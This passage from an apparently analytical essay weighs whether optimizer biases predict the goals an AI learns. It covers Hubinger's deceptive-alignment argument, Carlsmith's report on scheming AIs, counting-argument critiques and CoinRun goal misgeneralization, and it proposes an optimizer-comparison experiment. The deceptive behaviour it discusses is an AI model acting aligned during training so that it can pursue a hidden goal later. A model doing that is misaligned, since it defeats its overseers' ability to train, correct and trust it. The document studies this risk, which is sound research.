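They tested this on a small grid. For paths that led to the goal's former location, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the criterion classified them as goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized one route and wandered when it started elsewhere, the values were 72 and 69, so the criterion classified it as a device.

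The formula also shows that training behavior cannot distinguish between two goals that make every observed path equally likely, because their relative probability stays at its prior value $\eta$. Knowledge of the optimizer's bias could supply that prior, but only if we can translate a norm or a rank into a probability for each goal. Langosco and colleagues add that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

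### Arguments from training biases to goals

Writers on AI alignment have drawn conclusions about goals from much looser descriptions of training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers a system that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. In training, it behaves the same as a system with the intended goal, so Hubinger argues that we can judge which one to expect only from the biases of training.

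Hubinger considers two cases. In the first, path dependence is high, so similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on the order in which training builds each part. Correcting a rough goal such as "go right" then takes many small changes, each improving performance less than the last. Turning it into a long-term goal takes only one change, after which a model that understands its training has its own reasons to perform well. Gradient descent favors the change that improves performance fastest, so Hubinger expects the deceptive model in this case.

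If path dependence is low, all training runs arrive at much the same solution, which Hubinger takes to be a simple one. He measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to write down what the network does. This favors deception, because a deceptive system can have almost any long-term goal, including one that is very short to write down, while an aligned system has to specify the intended goal or something that points to it. A bias toward faster computation would disfavor deception, since the deceptive system has to work out again why it should cooperate. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because the smallest networks that can fit their data tend to generalize badly. He leans slightly toward expecting low path dependence but warns that researchers understand these biases poorly.

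In the small models where researchers have proved results, the importance of the initialization varies. It can decide where Adam ends in a deep linear network, but it hardly matters for SGD with label noise in the regression with squared weights. So the degree of path dependence depends partly on the optimizer, the noise and the length of the run, and it is unlikely to be the same across all of deep learning.

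Hubinger's argument about the fastest improvement also depends on the optimizer, because the change that lowers the loss fastest varies with how step size is measured. Muon's equal steps across directions would also reduce the advantage of the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Hubinger states the argument for gradient descent in general and does not distinguish these cases.

Carlsmith (2023), in the report *Scheming AIs*, examines the argument from simplicity and finds the term "simplicity" unclear, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that a network uses for an algorithm, because training has a limited number to work with and an algorithm that needs fewer leaves more for other tasks. The extra reasoning of a deceptive system might require parameters, which would count against such a system.

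He also estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. A capable model already needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so a goal adds only the parameters needed to pick out one of these concepts. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, an efficient code can pick out an average one with at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. A preference for simplicity would have to be extremely sensitive for this difference to decide the outcome.

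Carlsmith also notes an odd consequence of the argument. If training strongly favored the simplest possible goal and the path it took did not matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, provided that was the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored.

The optimizer results in this field concern norms, ranks and traces, which do not measure simplicity in either sense. A rule that is short to write down need not have the smallest norm. In the five-weight model, going right is arguably the simpler rule because it uses one weight instead of four. The Euclidean margin favored it, but the maximum-coordinate margin did not.

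### Doubts about such inferences

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a related argument, that training will probably produce a deceptive system because more goals are compatible with deception than with honesty. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. One experiment trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost none of the functions that fit those problems add other numbers correctly, yet trained networks do generalize.

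In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on other data. The networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Their parameters lay close to the path of an ordinary SGD run that ended with 98.5% test accuracy, so ordinary training avoided nearby solutions that fit the training data but generalized poorly. The optimizer may not be the only cause, since randomly drawn parameters also tend to produce simple functions.

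Hubinger replied that the argument should count parameter settings rather than functions. A simple function leaves many parameters free to take any value, so more settings produce it, and this way of counting correctly predicts generalization. This answers the objection about overfitting but makes the conclusion depend on which settings training tends to reach. Guess-and-check can estimate the share of settings that produce each function for a dozen images, but not for a model that can reason about its own training.

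Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks make deception less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and a deceptive system would have to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. This is also an inference from a bias to a goal, and it has the same gaps. A cue that is subtle in the input can produce a large difference in a hidden layer, depending on what the network has learned.

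Their other objection concerns the last of the four requirements. In their view, a system learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and a goal is only a compact description of the resulting behavior, so there may be no single goal to forecast. Belrose later clarified that they were not denying that a goal can describe some AI systems well, and added that the kind of simplicity that networks favor is very unlikely to be program length. This dispute matters less for testing forecasts than it seems to, because both sides can agree on what an agent does when the coin is behind it.

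In a later discussion of the essay, one commenter cited CoinRun against the counting argument. Countless strange rules would fit a training set in which 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, but the agents learned to seek the coin. Another commenter objected that CoinRun agents are far from able to scheme. A system that could scheme would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so extra training levels would not narrow down its goals in the same way. The CoinRun result is therefore relevant to accidental proxies such as "go right", but is only weak evidence about deception.

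A May 2026 post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, restates the general form of these arguments. If a space contains many more bad goals than good ones, a bad goal is more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect a good one. Knowing how a given optimizer selects among solutions would provide such a reason, or a reason to expect a bad one. So far, neither side has derived a prediction that differs between SGD, Adam and Muon.

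### An experiment that could test a forecast

Langosco and colleagues used Adam in all their experiments, so their results do not show whether another optimizer would have led to a different goal. CoinRun is well suited to testing this. Researchers would train the same network on the same levels with SGD, Muon, and Adam at two learning rates. They would place the coin at a random position in a small share of these levels, between 0 and 2%. Every agent may go right if there are no such levels, or seek the coin if there are too many, and either result would hide any effect of the optimizer.

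The researchers would have to publish their forecast before the main runs. To make it, they could measure how fast agents trained with each optimizer learn to follow the coin when its position is random, and how fast they learn to go right when the coin is invisible. From these speeds they would predict which optimizer's agents will seek the coin most often in the main runs. They could not simulate the runs with central flows, because the existing flows do not cover PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Langosco and colleagues used.

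Researchers would compare agents at equal skill, for example when each first completes 95% of the training levels. Otherwise an optimizer might seem to favor "go right" only because its agents had learned less. The test levels would put the coin where an agent has to turn back or make a detour to reach it, so that agents rarely get it by accident. Testing a policy that cannot see the coin would show how often that still happens. Some levels would have a wall that agents can pass through, to distinguish agents that go right from agents that go to the wall.

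The number of seeds matters more than the number of test levels, because testing one agent on a thousand levels still measures only one training run. If the share of levels in which an agent seeks the coin has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds, an experiment with 20 seeds per optimizer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference between two optimizers. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours per run, so 80 runs would take about 2,400 GPU-hours, plus time for tuning and the preliminary measurements.

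A second forecast should use the data and architecture but ignore the optimizer, so that it predicts the same behavior for all four groups. Knowing the optimizer's bias is useful only if it leads to better predictions than this second forecast.

Finally, the researchers could record the play of one skilled agent and train new networks to imitate it, again changing only the optimizer. All the networks would then learn from the same fixed examples and could come close to the exact fit that the theorems assume. If the optimizers led to different goals only when agents collected their own experience, the difference would probably come from that experience.
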